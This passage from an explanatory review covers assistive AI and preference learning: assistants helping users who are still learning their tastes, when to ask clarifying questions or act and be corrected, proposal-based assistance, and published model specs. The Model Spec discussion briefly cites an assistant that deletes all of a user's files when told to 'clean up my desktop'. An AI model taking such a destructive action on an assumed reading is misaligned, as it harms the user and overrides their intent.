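however long the two stay together, where $\mu_i$ is the success rate of dish $i$, $f_i$ is how often the user asks for it, and the star marks the best dish. For a user who asks for the better of two dishes only 60% of the time, with success rates 0.2 apart, the limit is about 10 lost dinners over a lifetime.

The same rule can fail badly when the user is still learning what they like. Suppose takeaway pleases the user on 60% of evenings, and they know this. The assistant can also make a curry that would please them on 80% of evenings, but they have never had it. They ask for it once and it disappoints. If they rate each meal by its average so far, they now rate the curry at zero and ask for takeaway, and the assistant soon serves takeaway every night. The user never tries the curry again, so they don't change their mind,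 and each new request makes takeaway look to the assistant more like their settled favourite. Each later dinner has an expected loss of 0.2 compared with the curry.

Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the user is a greedy learner choosing between a known and an unknown option in a setting like this one. The average regret per dinner then never falls to zero. The assistant mistakenly treats the user's errors as independent slips, which would cancel out as it counted requests over many evenings, but a learner's early error causes the later ones. A purely greedy user would have got stuck without the assistant too, but one who occasionally asks for something at random would have escaped eventually. A copying assistant can prevent this by ignoring the occasional request for curry.

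Recommender systems can have a similar problem. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a system that offers two items at a time to a user who judges new items by their resemblance to ones they have already tried. A small early bias in what the system shows also biases what the user learns. The user may then reject the best item and miss the chance to find out that they were wrong. The paper's method for choosing pairs has regret that grows roughly as $T^{1/2+\gamma}$ over $T$ rounds, where $\gamma$ ranges from 0 for a fast learner to 1/2. At 1/2, the user's estimates never settle on the truth, and the system's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

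The assistant can avoid the trap by making sure the user keeps trying both dishes. Suppose it serves takeaway on evenings 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and curry on evenings 2, 8, 32, 128 and so on, whatever the user asks for. On all other evenings it serves the dish the user has requested most often. The user eats each dish infinitely often, so the average for each dish approaches its true rate, and eventually the user requests the better dish most often. The forced evenings, 10 of the first 1,000, make up a share of the total that shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues use this argument to prove that average regret can fall to zero with any user who most often requests whichever dish has the best average so far. They don't show how long this takes, and with so few forced evenings it could take a very long time.

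Copying a learner is safer when the learner eats what they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a watcher who doesn't intervene and always predicts that the learner's last choice is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the watcher's total regret is at most 1 more than the learner's own, so if the learner explores enough to do well alone, the watcher also does well. Neither condition holds in the curry example, because the user explores too little and the assistant's choices determine what the user can learn.

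### Poor learners who are easy to help

Some people follow a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. They ask for the same dinner again if they enjoyed it, and for something else if they didn't. This is a poor way to learn, because one bad dinner makes them switch however many good ones came before it. If a user enjoys one dish 70% of the time and another 50% of the time, they eat the worse one on 37.5% of evenings forever. Over 1,000 dinners they lose about 75 enjoyable ones, compared with the 16 or so that the Lai and Robbins formula gave for good bandit rules.

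This user is ideal for an assistant, though, because their requests reveal every reward. If the assistant serves curry, a request for more curry means the user enjoyed it, and any other request means they didn't. The assistant can then use these rewards to run any bandit method, including the best one, instead of simply serving what the user requests. Chan and colleagues conclude that the pair can do as well as an ideal learner who tastes the food directly, although the user alone never stops making the same mistakes.

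What counts is how much the requests reveal. If the assistant serves the wrong dish with probability at most $f$ in some round, the user's requests up to then must have carried at least

$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which of the $N$ dishes is best. The requests are the assistant's only evidence, and nobody can reliably pick one item out of $N$ without receiving nearly $\log_2 N$ bits. For 16 dishes and a 10% error rate the minimum is 2.6 bits. For two dishes the bound is zero or less, so it excludes nothing. The user also can't pass on information they don't have. An assistant that always serves its current best guess may therefore fall short, because it never gives the user a reason to revise their requests.

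A user who said "that was nice" after dinner would be just as easy to help. Chan and colleagues make the same point with a user who asks for dish 1 after a good dinner and dish 0 after a bad one, regardless of what they want next. Users in the model can't speak plainly, so it poorly describes a household where people talk at dinner.

Few users of recommender systems rate anything. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that sees only whether the user accepts each suggestion. The user rejects an item only when another is clearly better on their experience so far. A curious user accepts nearly everything at first, so acceptances are weak evidence of what they like. The system keeps suggesting items until the user has enough experience to judge, then drops each one they reject. To cut the chance of settling on the wrong item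 from 5% to 1%, a system that saw how much the user liked each item would need about one and a half times as many rounds. With a standard type of user, this system needs about five times as many, and Yao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate.

### What the simulations found

Chan and colleagues tested their theory in games with four options and 50 rounds. The options' success rates were independent, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so a player who knew them would enjoy 40 rounds on average and one who chose blindly would enjoy 25. The simulated users followed either one of five standard learning rules or a policy that used the true success rates but sometimes made mistakes. For each type of user, they trained a neural network as the assistant and averaged the results over 100,000 games.

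The win-stay, lose-shift user had a regret of about 7 without help and 3.5 with its assistant, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted policy. Across a larger set of policies, assisted regret was lower when the user's first five choices gave more information about the best option, with a correlation of -0.82. The theory predicts this, but most of the policies were variants of two rules, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent policies would be.

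The table shows how many enjoyable rounds the assistant added or removed, depending on what kind of user its training had prepared it for.

| How the user really chooses | Assistant trained for this user | Assistant trained for a greedy learner who slips | Assistant trained for someone who knows their tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy learner who slips | +2.13 | +2.13 | -3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | -1.97 |
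| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | -0.19 |
| Upper-confidence rule with errors | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | -0.71 | -1.09 | -1.50 |
| Knows their tastes but slips | +1.46 | +0.24 | +1.46 |

An assistant that mistook a learner for an expert did worse than no help at all in four cases out of five. Mistaking an expert for a learner was a much milder error. The assistant trained for a greedy learner still helped experts slightly, and those trained for three of the other learning rules helped them by 1.17 to 1.28. This is a good reason to assume, when in doubt, that a user is still learning, but the kind of learner the assistant expects also matters. The greedy learner gained only from the assistant trained for it, and the assistant trained for a Gittins user made most of the other users worse off.

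The Gittins row also shows that the trained assistants were imperfect. An assistant can always match an unaided user by serving every request, so a loss of 0.71 for an assistant trained for the right user must come from the training.

Even an assistant that only watches can go wrong if it assumes that users already know their tastes. Chan and colleagues let an observer see five choices, then compared the probability density it gave to the true success rates under two assumptions about the user. For three of the five learning rules, an observer that assumed the user knew their tastes had a worse estimate than if it had seen nothing, because it mistook early experiments for preferences.

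### Explore, observe, exploit

In the experiments above, the assistant could watch every request and still decide what to serve, so it never had to stop helping to learn. Chan and colleagues also had the assistant and user take turns choosing. This is harder for the pair, because the assistant has to choose in early rounds, when it knows little, and the user has to choose in late rounds, when they may make a mistake that the assistant could have avoided. Assistance still lowered regret for the greedy learner, the win-stay, lose-shift user and the upper-confidence user.

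Only the third arrangement makes the assistant choose directly between helping and observing. In each round, it either picks an option itself or lets the user pick, and it sees the user's choice only when the user picks. The trained assistant first explored by picking options evenly, so that the user could try them all. It then let the user pick for a while and observed those choices. For the remaining rounds, it picked the user's apparent favourite itself. When researchers trained the assistant for a user who already knew their tastes, it skipped the exploring phase.

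The assistant sacrifices very little by letting the user choose in the middle phase. Suppose the user has tried each of four dishes once. Under the simulations' assumptions, a dish they enjoyed has a 2/3 chance of pleasing them again. The assistant doesn't know which dishes they enjoyed, so any dish it picks has a 1/2 chance. Letting the user choose is therefore better for tonight's dinner as well as for learning. The user also still gets a dinner, whereas in the earlier example they had to do all the cooking when the assistant held back.

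The real sacrifice comes in the exploring phase. After one good curry, the user would choose curry again and have a 2/3 chance of enjoying it. If the assistant serves something new instead, the chance falls to 1/2, so the user gives up a 1/6 chance of enjoying dinner to learn about another dish. With 50 dinners ahead, this is often worthwhile. The assistant takes over at the end only because the user still makes mistakes when choosing. If the user never did, the assistant could leave the choice to them and lose nothing.

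This sequence is therefore weak support for withholding help. The assistant steps aside because it has spent the earlier rounds making the user the better judge. Win-stay, lose-shift is also less appealing under this arrangement and under turn-taking. The user now has to eat whatever dinner they request, so a request that only means "not that again" can get them a bad one.

Someone who is still experimenting can also reveal things that an expert can't. A person who has settled on curry shows that they like it best, but not whether takeaway is nearly as good or much worse. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that the moment when a learner gives up on an option carries this information. If they soon abandon takeaway it is probably much worse, and if they keep going back to it the two must be close. For some success rates, the average error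 in an observer's estimate for option $i$ is at least

$$\frac{1}{16\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the learner tries it. Halving this minimum takes four times as many tries. The degree of a preference matters when the favourite is unavailable or takes twice as long to make.

Guo and colleagues' estimators rely on knowing which learning rule the person follows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the learner's average regret vanishes. They prove that an observer is then guaranteed to find the best option, but not to learn how the others compare. If a learner orders curry every evening from the first, an observer can never tell whether they love it or are indifferent to all food. If a person tries dishes at random for a month and then commits to the best one, their choices during that month reveal nothing about their tastes, because those choices didn't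 depend on what the person enjoyed.

### People who get suggestions

All these users were simulated, but several of the same researchers also studied real people in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018). They recruited 52 people online to play games of 30 pulls on six slot machines with unknown payoffs from 0 to 4. In each round, the player named a machine, saw which one the assistant recommended, and then chose freely. The assistants also saw the payoffs, so the study tests how advice affects learners, not whether an assistant can work out what they enjoy.

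Four algorithms gave the advice: UCB, a horizon-aware version of UCB whose bonus for uncertainty shrinks to zero by the last pull, and two greedy rules, one that picked at random 10% of the time and one that did so 90% of the time. Without assistance, people had an average regret of 23, about the same as UCB (23) and horizon-aware UCB (22). The two greedy rules had 36 and 40.

An algorithm's performance when playing alone poorly predicted how well it advised people. Only the horizon-aware assistant helped people do better than they did on their own. People did 6 points better on average with it than with ordinary UCB, although the two algorithms were 1 point apart when they played alone. The mostly greedy rule did 13 points worse than UCB when playing alone, yet people did about as well with it as with UCB.

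Players switched to the recommended machine immediately after seeing the recommendation only about 4% of the time, or roughly once a game, but the advice did help later. Playing alone, people took 5.4 pulls on average to reach a machine that the horizon-aware assistant would have recommended, and with its advice they took fewer than 2. An assistant that can only make suggestions therefore can't follow the exploration schedule above, which requires the assistant to decide what the user tries and when. It has to allow for users who consider its advice but don't always follow it.

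Pandya and colleagues also divided the players into 21 who explored and then settled, and 31 who kept exploring. In the first group, 57% had their best game with the horizon-aware assistant, compared with 16% in the second. The second group more often did best with the mostly greedy assistant. The researchers suggest that people do better with an assistant that explores as they do. This is plausible but tentative, because they sorted the players by hand, luck strongly affects a game of 30 pulls, and the second group's average regret was about the same with both assistants.

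Real learners may also misjudge what they have experienced. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated users who give losses more weight than gains and overestimate small probabilities. Their assistant observes what type of outcome each choice produced, but not what that outcome is worth to the user. It estimates the values that best explain the user's choices given these distortions, then corrects for the distortions and picks the option with the highest average value.

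When the riskier of two options was better, the assistant raised the average total from 81.98 to 84.12, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. An unbiased UCB player earned 100.44. When the safer option was better, the user's caution was an advantage, and the assistant lowered the total from 161.41 to 159.18. These effects are small, given that the assistant had been told exactly how the user's judgment was distorted. The simulation also can't show whether caution is an error at all. Someone may simply prefer a reliable dinner to one that could be brilliant or terrible, and an assistant that corrects for this is overruling them.

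### Chan's second thoughts

Lawrence Chan, who led the assistive bandit paper, criticized it in 2026. Chan still thinks it matters that people discover their preferences by living with the results, and regards the proof that a copying assistant can get stuck as the main contribution. But Chan thinks the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and it now seems obvious to Chan that informative users are easier to help. Chan also thinks a small application with real human data would have been more valuable than several of the theorems, and that training a neural network on simulated users avoided the question of how to build such an assistant in practice. Hardly anyone in AI safety has built on the work, according to Chan, mainly because assistance games proved too hard to apply to large models.

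The criticism about human data is the most serious. The assistants worked well when researchers told them how the user learns, and the table shows how much harm a wrong assumption can do. Nobody knows which row a real person belongs in, or whether that person stays in one row from week to week. Pandya and colleagues' experiment only partly addresses this, because their assistants could see the payoffs.

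Chan is only partly right that the work led nowhere, because Koller and colleagues extended the model directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues name it as the closest work to their own, but they leave open what an observer could gain by acting through the learner, which is the situation Chan and colleagues set up. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to robots that people steer by remote control. The robot plans with a model of how the operator learns, so that its movements help the operator understand it and steer better.

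The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues shows that assistance games are also more practical than Chan's verdict implies, but its users had a definite house in mind. Outside assistance games, *DiscoverLLM* (2026) addresses users without a settled goal. It trains language models with a simulated user who forms intentions during the work, and rewards the models for helping that user discover what they want. The resulting models did better at this with real people too. Helping someone form a goal also lets the assistant influence what the goal becomes. The bandit model avoids this by fixing in advance how much the user will enjoy each dish.

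## Should an AI assistant ask first, or act and be corrected?

Many users know what they want but leave part of it out of the request. An assistant can then ask what they meant, or act on its best interpretation and let them correct it. People face the same choice with one another, and the bartender experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues shows what they consider when making it.

As described earlier, participants asked more when the customer's preference was unclear and the drinks list was long. They could also list every drink, only the cocktails, or only the soft drinks. When the list was long but the customer almost certainly wanted one kind, they tended to list only that kind.

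Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with a model in which people first judge how much they stand to lose by answering straight away. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink. Listing only the right kind is worth 1, listing only the wrong kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the tedium of the full list. A bartender who knew the preference could always earn 1, so the expected regret of the best direct answer is the smaller of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. The probability of asking is then

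$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\tau\,(\min(\epsilon,\delta) - c)\right)},$$

where $c$ is the regret at which people ask half the time, and $\tau$ is how sharply they respond to differences in regret.

If the two kinds are equally likely and the long list has a $\delta$ of 0.4, the regret is 0.4. With a short list and a $\delta$ of 0.1, it falls to 0.1. If the bartender is 95% sure what the customer wants, the regret is at most 0.05, however long the list is. So people should ask only when they have neither a good guess nor a tolerable catch-all answer.

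The second experiment, with about 120 people, replaced answers with actions. The mistakes ranged from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were no more inclined to ask when a request had three possible readings than when it had two. Their ratings for acting without asking fell by about 26 points out of 100 with the second reading and by another 8 with the third. Part of this drop may come from how the ratings were collected. Each cabinet had its own slider, so someone who was just as ready to act, but unsure which cabinet to open, would have rated each one lower.

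In both experiments, the scene ended with the participant's choice. But in a real bar, a customer who hears a list of cocktails can say "something without alcohol, please", and the bartender loses a few seconds.

### Simulating the answer before asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took such corrections into account in REVOIR, their method for assistants built on language models. At each turn, the assistant does the following.

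1. It writes down several things the user might want (five in the question-answering tests) and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores serve as weights, so the result is a rough version of a belief.
2. It drafts an answer or action, or several, and estimates how well each would serve each possible intent. The weighted average is the expected reward of acting now.
3. It drafts several questions. For each one, it picks an intent from the weighted list, simulates the reply of a user with that intent, updates the weights and estimates the reward of the best action it could then take.
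4. If the user will be able to correct it, it also simulates their reaction to the drafted action and estimates how good a second attempt would be.
5. It subtracts the effort of reading and writing the messages, and asks only if the best question then has a higher value than acting.

The comparison is between

$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{act}}(b')\right] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}$$

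and

$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + \mathbb{E}\left[R(b'') - C_{\text{correction}}\right],$$

where $b$ is the current belief, $b'$ is the belief after an answer and $b''$ the belief after a correction. $R$ is the expected reward of an attempt, allowing for the chance that the user rejects it. The second part of $V^{\text{act}}$ drops out if the user accepts the first attempt or has no chance to reply.

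In the dinner example, suppose the assistant starts on dish A where the user can see it. If the user objects, as happens on three evenings in ten, the assistant can still make a dish B worth 8, but having to object annoys the user by 1. Acting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (8 - 1) = 9.1. Asking first is worth 9, even with a perfect answer, because the question annoys the user by 1 every evening. The assistant should therefore start cooking.

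More generally, asking is better only if its cost is below

$$(1-p)(L + k),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the best guess is right, $L$ is what the user loses because the assistant had to start again, and $k$ is the trouble of objecting. Here that limit is 0.9. But the formula assumes that the user always notices the mistake in time. If they notice only 80% of the time and otherwise get the wrong dinner, acting is worth 8.68 and the assistant should ask.

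### Fewer questions when the user can object

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings and a correct answer for each meaning. A second language model played a user who had one meaning in mind. In one version of the test, the conversation ended after the assistant's first answer, while in the other the user corrected any answer that didn't fit the intended meaning.

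When the first answer was final, REVOIR gave more correct answers than models that reasoned in words about what to do next. Two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR was more accurate than all the alternatives.

REVOIR also changed its behaviour in line with the dinner arithmetic. In a comparison using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, it asked fewer questions once corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose with every other method.

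More reasoning did not have the same effect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR at five levels of reasoning effort. It asked very few questions above the second-lowest level, and its answers didn't become steadily more accurate. They think the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether the question needed clarifying. They found similar trends in other reasoning models, but these were also small and cheap, so the largest models may behave differently.

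The second test, ADAPT, takes place in a text-based simulation of a household with more than 230 objects. A user gives the assistant a cooking task, such as making an omelette for breakfast, but doesn't state their preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
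| REVOIR, shown examples of other users' preferences | 56–59% |
| REVOIR, no examples | 50–52% |
| Model fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 44% |

With the examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. Without them, it did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, whereas the other assistants could ask along the way. The best version still missed about four in ten preferences.

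Concern for the user's time explains little of the reduction in questions. In ADAPT, the researchers set the penalty for a question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. A question was therefore worth asking if it raised expected satisfaction by as little as 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR must have stopped asking mostly because it predicted that further answers would make no difference to the meal. In the question-answering test, a question of up to 100 words and a reply of up to 50 carried no penalty, even for the interruption.

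Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did check what would happen if each exchange had one. They scored the results of the small model as

$$\text{correctness} - \alpha \times (\text{number of questions and corrections}),$$

with correctness between 0 and 1, and chose the best settings of each method for each $\alpha$. REVOIR came out ahead whenever $\alpha$ was above 0.008 if the first answer was final, and above 0.002 if users could correct it. Someone who would give up even one percentage point of correctness to avoid an exchange would therefore be best served by REVOIR.

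REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together, as with the two unreliable clues about dinner. It also can't yet plan to do part of a job, ask and then continue, and it assumes the user leaves all the physical work to the assistant.

The simulated users are a more serious limitation, especially for the result about corrections. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is reasonable but still leaves disagreement in about a fifth. REVOIR also held up when the simulated user was inattentive. But the simulated user is told which meaning is intended and checks every answer against it, while a person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer. If they want the year a film was made and get the year it came out, they may have no way to tell. Corrections are a safer substitute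 for questions when the user can easily see the result, as with dinner, than when the user relies on the assistant for the facts.

### Training a model to ask better questions

REVOIR simulates replies every time it makes a decision. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) instead uses simulated replies during training, so that the finished model asks good questions without having to simulate replies.

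The researchers started from very detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and turned the rest into an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, a small model (Qwen3-8B), then asked questions of a simulated user who knew the full description but never volunteered anything. It then wrote its own description of the image, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that its description contained.

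Some of the simulated users were patient and answered everything. Others lost patience after $p$ questions, with

$$\Pr(p \le b) = (b/B)^{1.5},$$

where $B$ is the maximum number of questions. With a maximum of ten, such a user has a 35% chance of stopping after five or fewer. The table shows the share of hidden details that each assistant recovered on new images when it could ask one question per hidden detail.

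| Assistant | Without asking | Patient user | Impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15% | 28% | 28% |
| Trained with patient users | 14% | 78% | 69% |
| Trained with impatient users | 18% | 76% | 66% |

The first column shows that training barely improved the assistant's guesses, so nearly all the gain came from the questions. Practice with impatient users brought no clear advantage, even with such users, though one might have expected it to teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first.

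The assistants learned what to ask but not when to stop, because the number of questions was fixed during training. When they could choose how many to ask, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. REVOIR, by contrast, focuses on whether to ask at all.

Seventy-six people then tried the untrained assistant and the one trained with patient users, in three rounds each. In every round, they looked at a photograph, asked for an image like it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The image appeared only at the end, so they couldn't correct it.

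| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in all questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant's questions brought the image closer to the photograph, by about twice as much on a standard measure of similarity, and the rounds were shorter. But its questions were about 21 words longer on average and the replies about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured effort by counting only questions, which would not have captured this extra reading and writing. It is unclear why people stopped sooner. They may have felt that they had said enough, as Pranav M R and colleagues suggest, or the long questions may have tired them.

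Pranav M R and colleagues describe their method in terms of the value of information, but their reward counted every hidden detail equally, whether or not the user cared about it. That makes it closer to information gain. Weighting the details by importance hardly changed the results, although the weights came from a language model, not from users. The participants also had an unusually definite goal, a photograph they could look at throughout. Someone who wants "a nice picture for the hallway" may have no answer to many of the same questions.

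### Proposals and the effort of judging them

An assistant can also show the user what it would do and wait for a yes or no. Programming assistants do this when they suggest a change to the code that the programmer can accept or dismiss. A proposal is less risky than acting, because nothing changes until the user agrees, and unlike a question, it moves the work forward. It resembles the pause in the off-switch game, except that the person in the game could judge the robot's plan without effort, and in practice judging a plan can be hard work. A programmer can check a three-line change in a minute, but a redesign of the whole program might take all afternoon to read.

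Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts a proposal with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\right)}.$$

$\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is for the user than the current state of the work, and $d$ is how far it departs from that state. The function $g$ turns this distance into effort, $\rho$ is how much the effort puts the user off, and $\kappa$ is how consistently the user responds. The user is more likely to accept than to reject only if $\Delta V$ exceeds $\rho\,g(d)$. A rejection can therefore mean that the proposal was bad or that checking it took too much effort.

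The assistant starts out uncertain about the user's goal and $\rho$, and learns about both from the responses. The table follows an example from Zhu and colleagues in which the benefit of a proposal equals its distance, effort grows with the square of the distance, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1. The last column gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one response helps distinguish nearby values of $\rho$.

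| Distance of the proposal | Benefit to the user | Chance of acceptance | Information about $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

The assistant learns little about $\rho$ from a small proposal, because even a user who hates checking things can check it, or from a huge one, because almost everyone rejects it. The most informative proposal is about 3 steps away, and the user will probably turn it down. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on benefit and effort, users are always more likely to reject the most informative proposal than accept it. They don't recommend aiming for that proposal, because learning about $\rho$ helps only if it leads to better proposals later.

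One study tested a planner that considers two proposals ahead, including what each possible response would teach it. In one simulated task, the user has a favourite among four branching paths, and the assistant has five proposals in which to guide the user to the end of that path. When large proposals were hard to judge, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs. A version that learned about the user the same way but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%, and a rule that always proposed the most valuable place never succeeded. When proposals were easier to judge, the planner did no better than the best simple method.

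In another task, the assistant had two proposals to get the user to one of two destinations. The user's preferred destination was worth 5 to them and the other 4, but the assistant didn't know which was which. It could also propose a halfway stop, worth 1 on the way to the preferred destination and -3 on the way to the other. The planner always proposed a halfway stop first, which was less helpful than a destination but let it learn from the user's response which way they wanted to go. It reached the preferred destination in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for a planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn. The average value rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, and an assistant that could ask the user which way to go wouldn't have needed the halfway stop.

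The model also accounts for only part of the user's effort. Effort makes the user less likely to accept a proposal, but Zhu and colleagues score only the final state of the work, so time spent studying and rejecting a proposal doesn't lower the score. If it did, the informative proposals that users mostly reject would look much less attractive. The model also assumes that people reject whatever is too much trouble to check. Some people instead approve long changes without reading them, and their "yes" is weak evidence that the assistant understood. The simulations involved no people, so they can't show how common either habit is.

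### What developers tell their models

AI companies also publish rules on when their models should ask. OpenAI has changed the wording of its rules several times in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. An early version listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. A later guideline, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The assistant should have identified which of its actions depended on assumptions about what the user meant, and asked about those where appropriate.

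The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that gets an ambiguous question should cover every reading if it can. It should check with the user if it expects them to regret the request on reflection, or if it sees an opportunity they may not have considered, and it should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want.

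An assistant can cover every reading of a request, as the bartender does by listing all the drinks. The answer is slightly longer, but it is right whichever reading the user meant. This works less well for actions. An assistant can explain two ways to tidy a desktop, but it can't both delete the files and keep them, so it has to ask, propose an action or choose something it can undo.

The Spec also limits what a model may do with its predictions about the user. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat the predicted regret as a decision the user made. REVOIR is compatible with this limit when it simulates replies to judge whether asking the user is worthwhile. The limit is harder to respect when the assistant decides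 not to ask, because it then acts on its prediction and relies on the user to object.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. Emphasizing character and virtue leaves more to the model's judgment when it decides whether to ask or assume.

Published rules are an uncertain guide to how models behave. OpenAI says its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for older models in *SpecEval*. They generated 20 test prompts for each rule in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had each company's own models judge whether its models had complied. Anthropic's models followed the rules 82% of the time,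 OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

These figures don't estimate how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers searched for prompts that would test each rule. Some failures were also caused by the rules' wording. One OpenAI rule told models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic safety advice, and the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. A rule to ask "when appropriate" could cause a similar problem, since a judge has to decide what was appropriate before deciding whether the model complied. REVOIR avoided this by scoring the outcome and counting the questions, which is a better test of whether an assistant asks at the right times.

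## Must the helper stop work while it waits for an answer?

REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, whereas most cooks would put the water on and ask while it heats. Many jobs include steps that are needed whatever the answer is, and an assistant that takes those steps first can help while it waits for information.

### The crust before the filling

Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies have the same crust. It can make the crust, ask her about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. The example comes from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) by Shah, Freire and colleagues, and Rohin Shah explained it on the podcast TalkRL.

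Some invented numbers illustrate the plan's value. The crust takes 40 minutes, the filling and baking take another 40, and there is flour for only one pie. The right pie is worth 10 if it is ready when Alice walks in, and 1 less for every ten minutes she has to wait. Apple is the most likely filling, with a probability of 0.4. If the robot does nothing until she is home, the pie is worth 2. An apple pie baked in advance has an expected value of 4. If the robot makes the crust in advance but leaves the filling until she is home, the pie is worth 6. The robot should bake its best guess in advance only if it is more than 60% sure of the filling.

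Shah and colleagues contrast this with reward learning, in which one part of a system works out what the person wants and another then acts on the result. Such a system can't leave a question for later, so if it starts while Alice is out, it bakes an apple pie. Reward learning is equivalent to a special case of the assistance game in which all communication comes before any action.

Another benefit of combining the two parts is that the assistant asks only about things it is likely to need. A household robot trying to learn the whole reward function might ask what colour its owner would paint the house, or where they would hide if aliens arrived from Mars. An assistant that also predicts its own future tasks can postpone the question about aliens until their arrival seems likely.

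The assistant can also learn from what the user does during a job and apply it before the job is finished. If someone starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward-learning robot would have to watch a whole demonstration before it could help with the next pie. Its design keeps it from helping with the first one, whether or not watching is the best way to learn.

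These arguments are about ideal agents. Shah says the paper is about whether the best possible agent would behave as we want, not how to build one. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues is some evidence that training can produce the same habit, since it dug out foundations when it still knew little about the finished house. The argument also doesn't count against training with human feedback. Shah distinguishes how a system learns in training from how it behaves afterwards, and human feedback could in principle train a robot to make the crust first.

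### Staying ready for a goal that comes later

Alice's robot could ask her what she wanted once she came home. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies a setting in which the assistant can't ask. In its delayed specification assistance game, the user reveals the whole goal at a random time. Until then the assistant learns nothing about the goal, and it can't make the user reveal it sooner. Similarly, a restaurant with no customers yet can't find out what the next one will order, but it can prepare ingredients that many dishes share. A driver without a passenger can't find out where the next one will be, but can wait near many likely passengers.

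Turner and colleagues prove that the value of any plan for the waiting period is the sum of two terms:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\right].$$

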